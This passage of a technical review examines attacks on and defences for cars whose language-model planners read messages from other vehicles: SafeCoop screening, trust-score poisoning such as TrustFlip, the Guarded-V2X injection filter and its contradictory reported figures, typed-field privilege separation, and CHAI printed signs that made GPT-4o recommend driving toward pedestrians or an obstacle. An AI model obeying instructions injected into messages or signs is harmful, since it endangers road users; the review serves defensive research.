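With GPT-4.1, the defence reached an F1 of 67.32% for falsified content with forged identities, 62.25% for falsified content alone, 51.05% for lost messages and 33.43% for delayed or replayed ones.

These percentages depend partly on the share of senders that are malicious. Suppose one of a car's three neighbours is an attacker. A useless defence that flagged every sender would have an F1 of 50%. If the attacker then invented three more cars, the same defence would reach 80%, because four of the six senders would be malicious. The slightly higher F1 with forged identities therefore does not prove that they are easier to recognise.

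The detection times help explain the low score for old messages. Gao and colleagues count the steps until the defence first flags each attacker, and they record 500 if it never does. The average for delayed and replayed messages was 2.1, so the defence must have flagged practically every attacker almost immediately. Since its F1 was still only 33%, it must then have stopped flagging many of them, flagged many honest cars, or both. A single early detection is not much help to a car that screens each new message separately.

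Gao and colleagues do not report a test with honest traffic, which would show how often the defence rejects good messages. Attacks are presumably rare, so the harm from rejecting good messages in normal traffic could outweigh the benefit during an attack. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports this kind of harm for cars that share neural network features instead of text. Corrupting one partner's data lowered detection accuracy by only 0.7 points, but two trust filters lowered it by 13 to 21 points, mainly because they suppressed useful data from honest partners. The filters and data differ from SafeCoop's, so the numbers do not carry over, but they show that a defence can reduce accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop.

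### Different models and the time they take

Gao and colleagues also ran the defence with five other models, once more against falsified content and forged identities. The distances in the last column are for a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second.

| Model used for screening | F1 | Time per check | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.65% | 0.74 s | 10 m |
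| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.51% | 3.10 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.32% | 0.98 s | 14 m |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.35% | 2.81 s | 39 m |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.48% | 0.73 s | 10 m |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.85% | 1.01 s | 14 m |

Two models scored a higher F1 than the 67.32% that the abstract reports as the highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score and was also among the fastest.

GPT-4.1-mini, which drove the cars, was almost useless at detecting false messages. A driving model of that quality cannot be expected to recognise them by itself, even with explicit instructions to do so.

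The three checks run in parallel, so they take about as long as the slowest, the consistency check, which is slow because it processes images. Gao and colleagues put the requirement for real-time driving at 20 to 500 milliseconds, and none of the models met it.

This delay does not affect the driving scores because the simulator pauses until every model has answered. On a real road, the car would travel another 10 to 43 metres before an honest warning reached its planner, and in LANTERN late warnings were much less useful than timely ones. The car could keep driving on its own sensors while it screened a message, but the warning would still arrive late.

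Writing the message also takes time. Chen and colleagues measured this with five other driving models in an environment based on LangCoop. Producing and sending a message in words took 1.3 seconds with the smallest model and about 8 seconds with the rest, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 18 to 118 metres. For the second of their two cars, honest messages in words raised the driving score by only 1 to 7 points, compared with 21 in SafeCoop. The benefit of cooperation, and therefore how much of it an attacker can take away, depends heavily on the driving model.

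No one appears to have published a repeat of SafeCoop with models from 2026. The wide spread in the table suggests that newer models would recognise more false messages, and they may also answer faster. But a better model would not fix the scoring, under which even a firewall that recognised every injected instruction could not reject one without support from another check.

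## Attacks on the trust scores that vehicles give each other

SafeCoop's defence rates each message as it arrives and keeps no lasting record of the sender. Researchers who work on shared sensor data, mostly without language models, have also built systems that keep a trust score for each vehicle. The score falls when a vehicle's reports conflict with other evidence, and if it is low, the system gives the vehicle less influence or excludes it. An attacker can ruin an honest vehicle's score so that the others stop using its data.

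### Choosing partners

The survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026) points out that false data may be harder to spot in the neural network features that cars share than in raw lidar data or lists of detected objects. Many defences therefore check the result after a car combines the shared features with its own data.

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ROBOSAC. A car first detects objects using only its own lidar. It then picks a few partners at random, adds their features to its own and detects objects again. If the two sets of results are similar enough, the car accepts the group without any vote among the partners. Otherwise it tries another group, and if it runs out of attempts, it relies on its own sensors.

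If a share *η* of the partners are attackers, the chance of finding at least one group of *s* honest partners in *N* attempts is

*p* = 1 − [1 − (1 − *η*)<sup>*s*</sup>]<sup>*N*</sup>.

With one attacker among five partners and groups of three, seven attempts give a 99% chance of picking at least one group without the attacker. The formula slightly overestimates the chance for so few cars, because it treats each choice of partner as independent. For three attempts it gives 88%, while counting the actual combinations gives 78%. Li and colleagues measured 77%.

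They tested ROBOSAC on simulated lidar data using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalises false detections. A car scored 63.5 alone and 78.0 with three honest partners. One attacker among the five partners cut the score to 39.7 without a defence, and ROBOSAC raised it to 77.3. The method relies on malicious data visibly changing the result. In *GCP*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that subtle changes can get past such checks, which look at one moment at a time and ignore how a sender's messages change over time.

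*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) searches more systematically. The car splits its partners into two groups, combines each group's features with its own, and compares the resulting maps of the road with the map from its own sensors. It accepts a group whose map matches its own and keeps splitting one whose map does not, until it has isolated the attackers or found enough honest partners. This took 6.7 checks on average and never more than 8, while ROBOSAC averaged 7.1 and once needed 46.

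The strongest attack reduced the map's accuracy from 40.5 to 14.3 out of 100, and CP-Guard restored it to 39.3. However, a car that ignored all other cars scored 37.1, so most of the benefit came from avoiding bad data rather than from using good data. The result also depends on how much disagreement the car tolerates. With a lenient threshold, it missed the attacker and scored 26.0. With a strict one, it rejected honest partners and scored 37.5, little better than ignoring the other cars. A successor, *CP-Guard+* (2025), looks for attackers in the features themselves, so it does not need to check final results.

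Both methods use the car's own view as the reference. *All Vehicles Can Lie* objects that the car's own data may not be trustworthy either.

### Trust built up over time

In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), a central computer collects lists of tracked objects from cars and roadside sensors. It estimates how far to trust each sender and each reported object, without assuming that any vehicle is honest. A sender gains trust by reporting objects already rated as real, and an object gains trust when trusted senders report it.

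For each sender, the computer keeps two running totals, *α* for supporting evidence and *β* for conflicting evidence. The trust score is *α* / (*α* + *β*). Conflicting evidence can count for more, so that a sender loses trust faster than it gains it. The computer also gives old evidence less weight, because an attacker may take over a vehicle at any time.

MATE penalises a sender for missing an object only if the sender should have been able to see it. It traces the paths of the lidar beams to find the areas that other vehicles or buildings block. In simulated junctions with four senders, it identified compromised senders with nearly 90% accuracy and removed 94% of the tracking error that the attacks had added.

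A simplified version of this scoring shows where it works and where it fails. Suppose cars A, B, C and D each start with *α* = *β* = 1, which gives a trust score of 0.5. In each round, agreeing with the majority adds 1 to *α*, and disagreeing adds 3 to *β*. These are the scores after five rounds:

| Situation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D invents a stopped car in full view of everyone | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
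| B, C and D all invent the same car | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Only D can see a real pedestrian, and silence counts as disagreement | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Only D can see a real pedestrian, and blocked views do not count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the scoring works as intended. In the next row, the majority is wrong, and the only honest car gets the score that the liar got in the top row. Unequal starting scores can prevent this. If A is a well-protected roadside sensor that starts at 0.98 and the three unknown cars start at 0.2, A outweighs all three combined. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest using such highly trusted senders, but anyone who hijacks one gains its influence.

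The last two rows show that the check for blocked views keeps D's score from falling after an honest report. Even with the check, the computer cannot determine whether the pedestrian exists. Under MATE's full rules, D's own report counts as slight evidence that the pedestrian is real, so a false claim that nobody can contradict may slowly gain trust. An attacker could also build up a good score by reporting honestly wherever others can see, then lie only about hidden places.

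ROBOSAC and CP-Guard fail differently from methods that rely on other vehicles' votes. Because the car relies on its own sensors, three vehicles sending false reports cannot outvote it, but it also has no direct way to confirm a pedestrian hidden from those sensors.

### TrustFlip: honest cars that disagree

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that exploits this without any false messages or compromised vehicles. The attacker puts a specially shaped object on the road. Lidar detectors tend to miss it from directly behind but detect it as a vehicle from other angles. Each car honestly reports what it detects, so the victim, which is directly behind the object, reports nothing there while the others report a vehicle. In the simplified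 scoring above, the victim's trust score would fall to 0.06 after five rounds.

It is difficult to design such an object because the victim and the other cars often see some of the same surfaces, so a change that hides the object from one can hide it from all. Liu and colleagues reduced this conflict by starting from three shapes that already look different from different sides:

- A car with a deformed rear still looks like a car from the side.
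- A panel behind an ordinary car disguises the car's rear and leaves its sides unchanged.
- Two parallel boards let laser beams pass between them from behind but look solid from the side.

They then refined each shape by computer, which required full knowledge of the detection software and, for some defences, the scoring method. On the road, the attacker would only need to see where the connected cars were and keep the object in front of the victim.

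The main tests used 430 short simulated scenes from the dataset OPV2V, each with two to five connected cars. Liu and colleagues also inserted the objects into real lidar recordings from the dataset V2X-Real. They tested MATE and three other defences. CAD compares maps of free and occupied space, LUCIA gives less weight to senders whose features differ from the rest, and MADE looks for senders whose data are statistically unusual. The table shows how often each defence penalised the victim when the most effective shape was used. Liu and colleagues propose TrustReflect as a remedy.

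| Defence and data | No attack | TrustFlip | TrustFlip with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, OPV2V | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MATE, V2X-Real | 27.8% | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| MADE, OPV2V | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| MADE, V2X-Real | 9.3% | 44.4% | 10.0% |
| LUCIA, OPV2V | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| CAD, OPV2V | – | 50.8% | 0.5% |

The headline figure of 87.76% is for MATE and counts ten-frame scenes. The figures for the other defences count single frames, and those for CAD count conflicts detected at the object's location. MATE may be especially vulnerable because it adds up repeated disagreements, and a single object produces a new disagreement in every frame. The real recordings were noisier, which interrupted this build-up but also led MATE to penalise a larger number of honest cars when there was no attack.

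The attack reduced average precision by up to 6.0 points. That loss occurred with LUCIA, in a setting where the share of frames with a penalised victim rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, so much of it must have had another cause, probably that the object itself was hard to detect. In the test with the 87.76% figure, average precision fell by 4.2 points. The harm depends on what only the victim could see. When Liu and colleagues ran no attack but excluded the victim from every frame, average precision fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points. In scenes they selected to favour the attacker, TrustFlip penalised the victim in up to 91% of cases and reduced average precision by up to 13 points.

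ROBOSAC was barely affected, because it compares all the detected objects at once and one disputed vehicle seldom changes the overall result. For the same reason, it could overlook a single invented vehicle. Liu and colleagues argue that if a defence is sensitive enough to catch one false object, an attacker can usually make it distrust an honest car.

### The prototypes and the remedy

The researchers built full-size versions of the parallel boards and the attached panel by hand and scanned them with a real lidar on a closed road. As intended, a standard detector missed a vehicle from behind and found one from the side. These prototypes used the starting shapes, and the computer-refined shapes exist only as 3D prints at 1:35 scale. Everything stood still during the scans, and no cars exchanged messages. The prototypes therefore support the claim that such objects can fool a lidar detector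 from one side, but the evidence for the effect on trust scores comes from simulation and edited recordings.

The objects may not need to be placed precisely. When Liu and colleagues rotated the simulated objects by random angles of up to 10 degrees, the deformed car still led MATE to penalise the victim in 85.7% of scenes.

With TrustReflect, each car applies the defence's test to its own data and marks any suspicious area as uncertain in its messages. Receivers leave that area out when they calculate trust. This needs one extra message field and no new training. It reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100%, depending on the defence and the shape.

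For MATE on OPV2V, the rate was still more than twice its level without an attack. TrustReflect also recovered only 0.9 of the 4.2 points of average precision lost in that test, so restoring a car's reputation does not necessarily restore what the group can see. A dishonest car could also misuse the remedy to withhold a real object without losing trust, although it could not use the mark to insert an invented one, because receivers discard data from a marked area. Liu and colleagues leave this problem open.

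### Several attackers at once

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, studied the wrong-majority problem in a system where cars save bandwidth by sending only the features that seem most important. Their main test used an existing attack called Pretend Benign, which leaves obvious objects mostly alone and changes features in places where the receiving car is unsure, so the false features look both normal and useful.

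The GLST defence calculates a trust score for each sender from three comparisons. Half of the score depends on differences in the places that matter most for detection, 30% on how far the sender's features are from everyone else's, and 20% on whether the features' overall pattern resembles the receiver's. The score determines how much weight the sender's features get.

The table gives average precision on OPV2V, again from 0 to 100. Without an attack, the system scored 91.

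| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

LUCIA did best against one attacker but poorly against two. It measures how far each sender's features are from the others', so attackers with similar features make each other look normal. With two attackers, LUCIA's average trust score was 0.68 for honest cars and 0.62 for attackers, while GLST's averages were 0.32 and 0.02, respectively.

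The comparison may make LUCIA look weaker than it is, because He and colleagues ran LUCIA on heavily averaged features. Liu and colleagues used the finest setting and found that averaging hides small differences. Oddly, ROBOSAC scored better with two attackers than with one, and He and colleagues do not explain why. Against a cruder attack with four attackers, ROBOSAC and GLST both scored 68. The comparison does not include a car that ignores all messages, so we can't tell how much of GLST's score came from cooperation.

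He and colleagues write that GLST resists coordinated attackers, but each attacker in their tests prepared its false features independently. Attackers who planned together could choose features that support the same false object, and those features would probably be harder to detect.

### From boxes to sentences

The wrong majority and the hidden hazard do not depend on the data format, so they also affect cars that exchange sentences. For example, forged identities can form the majority in SafeCoop's consensus check. TrustFlip's basic idea could also work against these cars, since two honest cars can describe the same object differently. But its shapes exploit lidar detectors, and Liu and colleagues did not test models that describe camera images.

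The comparison is harder with language. Software can calculate how much two boxes overlap, but if one car reports that the road ahead is clear and another that a van has stopped near the junction, it must first work out which stretch of road and what moment each message refers to, and whether the first car could see the van. A language model can help with this, as in SafeCoop, but its mistakes may make an honest sender look dishonest.

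An omission is also weaker evidence in a short description than in a list of detected objects. The list is supposed to be complete, so a missing vehicle suggests that the sender did not detect it. A short description leaves out most of what the camera shows, so not mentioning a parked van does not imply that the van is absent. A system that lowered a car's score for such omissions would penalise short descriptions, while one that ignored them would have trouble catching a car that conceals a hazard.

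Trust scores are also harder to apply to text in a prompt. LUCIA and GLST can multiply a sender's features by a small weight, which directly limits their influence. Software can't scale a sentence this way. It can remove the sentence or add a note that the sender is unreliable, but the model may still give the sentence too much weight despite the note. However, Hu and colleagues note in their survey of multi-agent driving that language makes cars' intentions and plans easier to inspect.

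A high trust score also does not protect against prompt injection, because a sender can earn one with months of accurate reports and then add an instruction to the next report.

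## Instructions inside authenticated advisories, and the Guarded-V2X filter

A signature identifies a message's sender and a trust score rates that sender, but neither shows whether the text contains instructions for a language model. Dewangan and Msahli designed Guarded-V2X to look for such instructions in written V2X information, such as roadside advisories, maintenance notices and operators' messages. It surrounds a language model with filters and checks.

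Guarded-V2X runs in a roadside unit, on a nearby edge server or in a control centre. It protects advisory models, whose answers can wait a moment. Dewangan and Msahli exclude steering, braking and collision avoidance, which need answers within milliseconds. The system also leaves the numeric fields of safety messages alone. Its test results therefore concern advisory services and do not show whether a car with a language-model planner would drive safely.

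### What counts as a successful attack

As in the formula given earlier, an attack succeeds if its input *x′* passes the signature check and the system's output *f*(*x′*) still falls in *Y*<sub>unsafe</sub>, the set of outputs that break the safety policy. Over *N* attacks, the success rate is

IASR = (number of attacks with *f*(*x′*) ∈ *Y*<sub>unsafe</sub>) / *N*.

IASR stands for "intrusion acceptance success rate". Dewangan and Msahli want to minimize it while keeping the delay under 150 milliseconds and blocking no more than 3% of honest texts.

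The attacker is either an authorised sender or someone whose text reaches the model by another route, such as a companion phone app. The attacks fall into five families:

1. A direct injection puts the instruction into a single message or operator's entry.
2. A two-turn injection uses one message to make an exception seem acceptable and a second to ask for it.
3. Tool escalation tries to make the model use software functions that it has no permission to use, or reveal stored data such as certificate records.
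4. An obfuscated attack hides the instruction from simple filters with another language, lookalike characters or altered words.
5. A long-context attack buries the instruction in a very long text, where the model may lose track of its original rules.

All five are attempts to change what the model does with its input. A plainly worded report of a crash that never happened is none of these, so even a perfect result on all five would not address false information.

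### From the incoming text to the decision

A rule filter first checks incoming text for typical injection phrases, words associated with forbidden tools, unusual encodings and lookalike characters. The filter is fast and contains no language model that an attacker could manipulate, but an attacker can choose different words. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against lists of banned phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A simple keyword filter tested in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) caught 3.5% of attacks and flagged 23% of a set of harmless texts that resembled attacks. Shire and Kim built it as a lower bound, so more careful rules may do better.

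The second layer is a classifier with 110 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the language model it protects. It gives each text a risk score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the text if the score is at or above a threshold *τ*. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate texts. Dewangan and Msahli chose *τ* = 0.42.

Such a classifier can recognise an attack that contains no banned phrase if the attack resembles its training data. Harmless texts that resemble attacks are harder to classify correctly. Shire and Kim's most accurate classifier had an F1 of 0.99 on familiar kinds of data but blocked 38% of the harmless texts in the difficult set. PromptGuard 2, a ready-made classifier with 86 million parameters, blocked only 15% of them but detected just 37% of attacks. Shire and Kim did not test road notices, which may well cause the same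 kind of false alarm because they consist largely of commands.

Guarded-V2X also controls which background documents, such as operating procedures, the model can look up. It accepts only documents on a signed list that records a digest of each one. If an attacker edits or adds a document, the system rejects it because its digest doesn't match the list. This protects the database well, but it doesn't help when an authorised person signs a wrong or manipulated document. It also doesn't cover the advisory itself, which the model has to read.

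The 13-billion-parameter language model must answer in JSON, a format of named fields. Ordinary software rejects any answer that does not fit a fixed schema and limits which tools the model can use and how often. An injected instruction therefore cannot make the system broadcast a paragraph of the attacker's choosing or call a tool that is not allowed. It can still lead the model to choose the wrong action from those the schema permits.

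*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes a similar restriction for models that read computer security logs. The model must label each log benign, suspicious or malicious and pick one of three prewritten remedies. This prevents it from outputting free text, but it can still label a log that records an attack "benign". The paper treats the restriction as a baseline rather than a complete solution.

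A fixed check on the output works best when it can look for something specific. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a program that scanned answers for a secret, which is a known string of characters, let no leaks through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on a model failed under extended testing. Scanning an answer can't show whether a speed advisory is justified, because that depends on the state of the road.

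Finally, several judges, some of them fixed rules and others language models, vote on the model's decision. They receive only the type of action, the risk score and the name of the tool so that, unlike with SafeCoop's checks, an attacker's text cannot reach them. They can reject a suspicious combination, such as a high-risk text that leads to the use of a powerful tool. But because they don't see the original message, they cannot tell whether a permitted action fits it.

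Dewangan and Msahli estimate the combined protection by multiplication. If layer *i* misses a share *P*<sub>i</sub> of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all *L* layers is

*P*<sub>bypass</sub> = *P*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub> × … × *P*<sub>L</sub>.

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if the same attacks defeat all three. Dewangan and Msahli acknowledge this and call the formula optimistic. Overlap is a real concern here because an unusual wording that contains no banned phrase may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

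### Results before calibration

The first test used direct injections against eight language models. The classifier's threshold was still at its default of 0.5, and the judges were switched off.

| Protection | Average success rate of attacks | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Safety prompt | 96.3% | 95.8–96.9% |
| Basic guardrail | 59.8% | 55.2–63.4% |
| Guarded-V2X, uncalibrated | 56.7% | 54.8–58.4% |

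The safety prompt, which tells the model to follow policy and refuse unsafe actions, made almost no difference. The basic guardrail checks the answer's format and blocks a list of forbidden actions. Guarded-V2X was only about three points better than this much simpler defence, and two points worse with GPT-4.5-Turbo. According to the paper, the classifier stopped most of the attacks that Guarded-V2X blocked, but the small difference suggests that format checks alone would have stopped nearly as many.

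The 100% in the top row is odd because it makes GPT-2, a 2019 model that is poor at following instructions of any kind, appear exactly as vulnerable as GPT-4o. The measure probably counts the texts that get past the filter, since one of the paper's charts labels it an "allow rate". Without a filter, every text gets through, whether or not the model then does anything unsafe. If Dewangan and Msahli counted that, the figure is not evidence that the models obeyed the attacks.

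### Three failures against none

The final test used the complete system, with the threshold at 0.42 and the judges switched on. Each configuration was run through 500 trials, which included two-turn injections, long contexts and several languages. Six unguarded models each produced three unsafe answers (0.6%), while Guarded-V2X produced none.

This difference is too small to be convincing. If the filter had no effect and three unsafe answers fell at random among 1,000 trials, half of them guarded, all three would land in the same half about 25% of the time. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5% before they rule out chance. Six failures against none would have met that standard. The result of 0 out of 500 is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%, which is higher than the rate measured without any protection.

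Six very different models, again including GPT-2, failed exactly three times each, which is also suspicious. The unguarded models already withstood 99.4% of the attacks, so the filter had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

The 57% from the first test and the 0% from the last are not directly comparable, because the attacks changed from direct to two-turn injections and the measure may have changed too. The paper's summary table places one above the other, as if calibration and the extra layers had lowered the rate. To show the effect of calibration, Dewangan and Msahli would have had to run the finished system on the original direct injections and report that result separately. They state only that the success rate stayed below 5% in every attack family.

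### Figures that cannot all be right

In the comparison with GPT-4.5-Turbo on the two-turn test, the paper claims that Guarded-V2X lowered the success rate by 34.1 percentage points, or 98.6%. The rate cannot have fallen that far if it started at 0.6%. The two figures are consistent with a fall from about 34.6% to 0.5%, so they may come from a different experiment or an earlier draft. The same passage gives success rates above 40% for Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini, although both are listed elsewhere at 0.6%.

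The comparison with other defences has a similar problem. It lists attack success rates of 8.4% for PromptGuard, 11.2% for PIGuard and 22.6% for the safety prompt, which, according to the text, come from the two-turn test. If so, attacks succeeded almost forty times as often with a safety prompt as with no protection. The table also includes CAPTURE as a competing filter, whereas Shire and Kim describe it as a benchmark for testing filters.

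The account of the first test contradicts the tables. According to the text, the rule filter and classifier reduced successful attacks to 7.3%, and the full system to less than 5%, but the tables show about 57%. The classifier's error rates don't fit the tables either. It reportedly missed 2.0% of attacks at a threshold of 0.42 and 6.9% at 0.55, so its miss rate at 0.5 should have been between those rates. Yet more than half of the attacks got past a system that included it. The gap is harder to explain because direct injections are presumably the easiest kind to recognise.

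Two of the classifier's results are mathematically impossible if they describe the same data:

- When the threshold rose from 0.30 to 0.42, the share of missed attacks fell from 2.4% to 2.0%. A higher threshold can only let more attacks through, or the same number.
- On roadside advisories, the classifier reportedly caught 95.8% of attacks and passed 96.9% of honest texts, with an AUROC of 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest text. Any attack above the threshold outscores any honest text below it, so the value must be at least 0.958 × 0.969, or about 0.93.

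Some of these may be copying errors that a corrected version could fix. For now, the paper has no reliable estimate of how many injections Guarded-V2X stops, so it is worth studying mostly for the filter's design.

### Delay, unfamiliar text and false alarms

The paper also reports that the filters, the restricted model and the judges together take up to 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases, but Guarded-V2X took 4.10 seconds in the two-turn test, about the same as the unguarded models. Dewangan and Msahli explain that the shorter time applies to the protection at the roadside and the longer one to a large model on a central computer. The discussion section gives a third figure of about 5 milliseconds, which their explanation doesn't account for.

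The delay that matters to a user is the total time until the advice arrives. At 100 km/h, a car travels 3 metres in 118 milliseconds and 114 metres in 4.1 seconds. The longer delay would be acceptable for a warning about roadworks 22 seconds ahead, but not for one about a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. This supports the decision not to use the system for collision avoidance.

The training and test texts came from simulated road scenarios, which scripts turned into attacks. Dewangan and Msahli used different templates for calibration and evaluation, which reduces the risk that the classifier merely memorised them. But texts from one generator can share patterns unrelated to attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect with 18 collections of benign and malicious prompts. Classifiers scored 8 to 16.5 AUROC points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100) when the test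 data came from the same collections as the training data than when they came from an unseen collection. His classifiers used a language model's internal activity rather than the text itself, so the size of the effect may differ for Guarded-V2X.

Dewangan and Msahli tested their classifier on two outside datasets. One contained database and command injections taken from network traffic, which are attacks on conventional software and have little in common with a manipulative road notice. The other, more relevant set consisted of 500 real roadside advisories that the researchers altered to create attacks. The impossible AUROC comes from this second set.

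False alarms would also be a bigger burden in service than in the test, where half of the texts were attacks. Suppose a control centre receives 10,000 honest texts and ten attacks in a day. A classifier that wrongly blocks 2.7% of honest texts would stop about 270 of them, along with at most ten attacks. Staff reviewing the blocked texts may soon stop reading them carefully.

### Typed fields instead of text

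A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by never giving the planner a sender's words. Conventional software reads the message and passes on only typed fields, each restricted in advance to a number, a yes-or-no value or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker has nowhere to write an instruction, so the defence does not depend on recognising malicious text.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on three office and software tasks. One language model, which cannot take actions, reads the outsider's text and fills in the typed fields. A second model receives only those fields and decides what to do.

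| Task | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers built it correctly. The loss in performance depends on how much of the useful information fits into the fields. A meeting time fits completely, but a description of a software fault does not, and the second model fixed about a third fewer bugs without that description.

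Roadworks can mostly be described without free text. In ETSI's *DENM-PDU-Descriptions*, an early version of the European warning format, the roadworks data cover closed lanes, restrictions, a speed limit, a recommended path and whether warning lights are on, and none of these is a free-text field. ETSI's *ITS CDD*, which defines the individual values, makes the speed limit a whole number from 1 to 255 km/h and offers codes for six kinds of roadworks, such as street cleaning or winter service. For American traveller information, SAE's phrase lists could replace free text, as long as the car takes the wording from its own copy of the list.

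Typed fields also make it easier to enforce a sender's permissions. David C, drawing on a discussion between two software developers, recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Software can check an event code directly against the permissions in the sender's certificate, but it would have to interpret a sentence about roadworks inside a breakdown report before it could check it.

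### The roadworks warning without free text

In the earlier example, the right-hand lane is closed 600 metres ahead, with a temporary limit of 70 km/h. The planner would receive the code for short-term stationary roadworks, the closed lane, the distance and the limit. The following table compares this with a system that copies the sender's text into the prompt.

| What the sender does | Planner that reads the text | Planner that reads typed fields |
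|---|---|---|
| Sends an honest notice | Gets the full notice | Gets the facts that have a field |
| Adds an instruction to an honest notice | Gets the facts and the instruction | Gets only the facts |
| Invents the roadworks | Gets a false warning | Gets the same false warning |
| Names the wrong lane | May move into the closed lane | May move into the closed lane |
| Lowers the limit to 20 km/h | Gets a false limit | Gets the same false limit |

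Only the second row shows a gain in security. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent manipulation through misinformation. Software can reject an absurd value, such as a temporary limit of 255 km/h, which ETSI's definition allows, but it cannot reject a plausible false one. The recommended path can also be false, and because it tells the driver where to go, a sender can still give this one kind of order.

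Some useful details would disappear, for example that a worker is waving cars through by hand. If the planner needs such details, a separate model can read the text and choose from a longer list of codes. An attacker could still inject instructions into that model and make it choose the wrong code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in a model that can only answer yes or no to whether a file is an invoice. A malicious file can trick that model into a wrong yes, but can't make it do anything else. Similarly, the worst result of an injected advisory would be a false fact in a typed field, which consistency and consensus checks may catch.

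Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also propose a stricter principle, that text from outsiders must never be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. A planner that uses V2X warnings cannot fully meet this principle, because the purpose of the warnings is to make it brake for hazards it cannot see, and braking for a false warning can cause a crash.

Typed fields also cannot replace Guarded-V2X when a model has to read free text, for example to summarize fifty maintenance notices for an operator. In such cases, filters and a restricted output can reduce the risk, and the operator can check a surprising summary against the original notices before acting on it.

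## Do models obey outside text? Tests with road signs and robot teams

If free text from a V2X message reaches a planner, the danger depends on how readily the planner obeys it. The studies described so far do not settle this, because SafeCoop scored injected instructions and invented hazards together, and the figures for Guarded-V2X contradict one another. Researchers have measured obedience more directly with other kinds of outside text: signs in front of a camera, sentences inserted into a driving prompt, and messages between robots on the same team.

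### Signs in the camera's view

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether an attacker can hijack a vehicle's decisions with a printed sign. The attacker can put the sign where the vehicle's camera will see it but cannot tamper with the vehicle or its software. They know roughly what the scene will look like and the wording of the developer's prompt, and they can test signs on the same model beforehand.

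CHAI designs a sign in two stages. First, a language model proposes short phrases, receives feedback on which ones changed the target model's answers, and builds up a list of candidates. An optimisation program then searches for the best combination of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It looks for the sign *π* that maximises the number of photographs *I*<sub>i</sub> for which

*f*(*p*, *g*(*I*<sub>i</sub>, *π*)) = *y*<sub>i</sub>.

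Here *g* adds the sign to the photograph, *p* is the developer's prompt, *f* is the model's answer and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the answer the attacker wants. A sign that works on many photographs is more likely to work in a view the attacker has never seen.

For the driving test, the researchers used DriveLM, a design in which the model answers a series of questions about six photographs, three facing forwards and three backwards, and then picks a manoeuvre. In a typical scene, pedestrians are crossing in front of the car and the right answer is to brake, but the sign directs the car to go ahead or turn. The researchers edited the signs into real street photographs, and no car moved in response to the answers, although the paper describes the test as a simulation.

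On the photographs used to design the sign, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL 2.5, a much smaller open model. The table below shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer on new photographs and in a test with a small robotic car.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
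| Small car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL chose the attacker's answer for a third of the new photographs even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was nearly always right without a sign but usually wrong with one. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it reads text better. If so, a more capable model is not necessarily safer, although both models are now old.

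In the test with the small car, a second vehicle blocked its way in a university corridor, so the right command was to stop. In one published explanation, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe. The model treated the sign partly as evidence about the route. A false V2X notice that the road is clear could have the same effect without containing any instruction.

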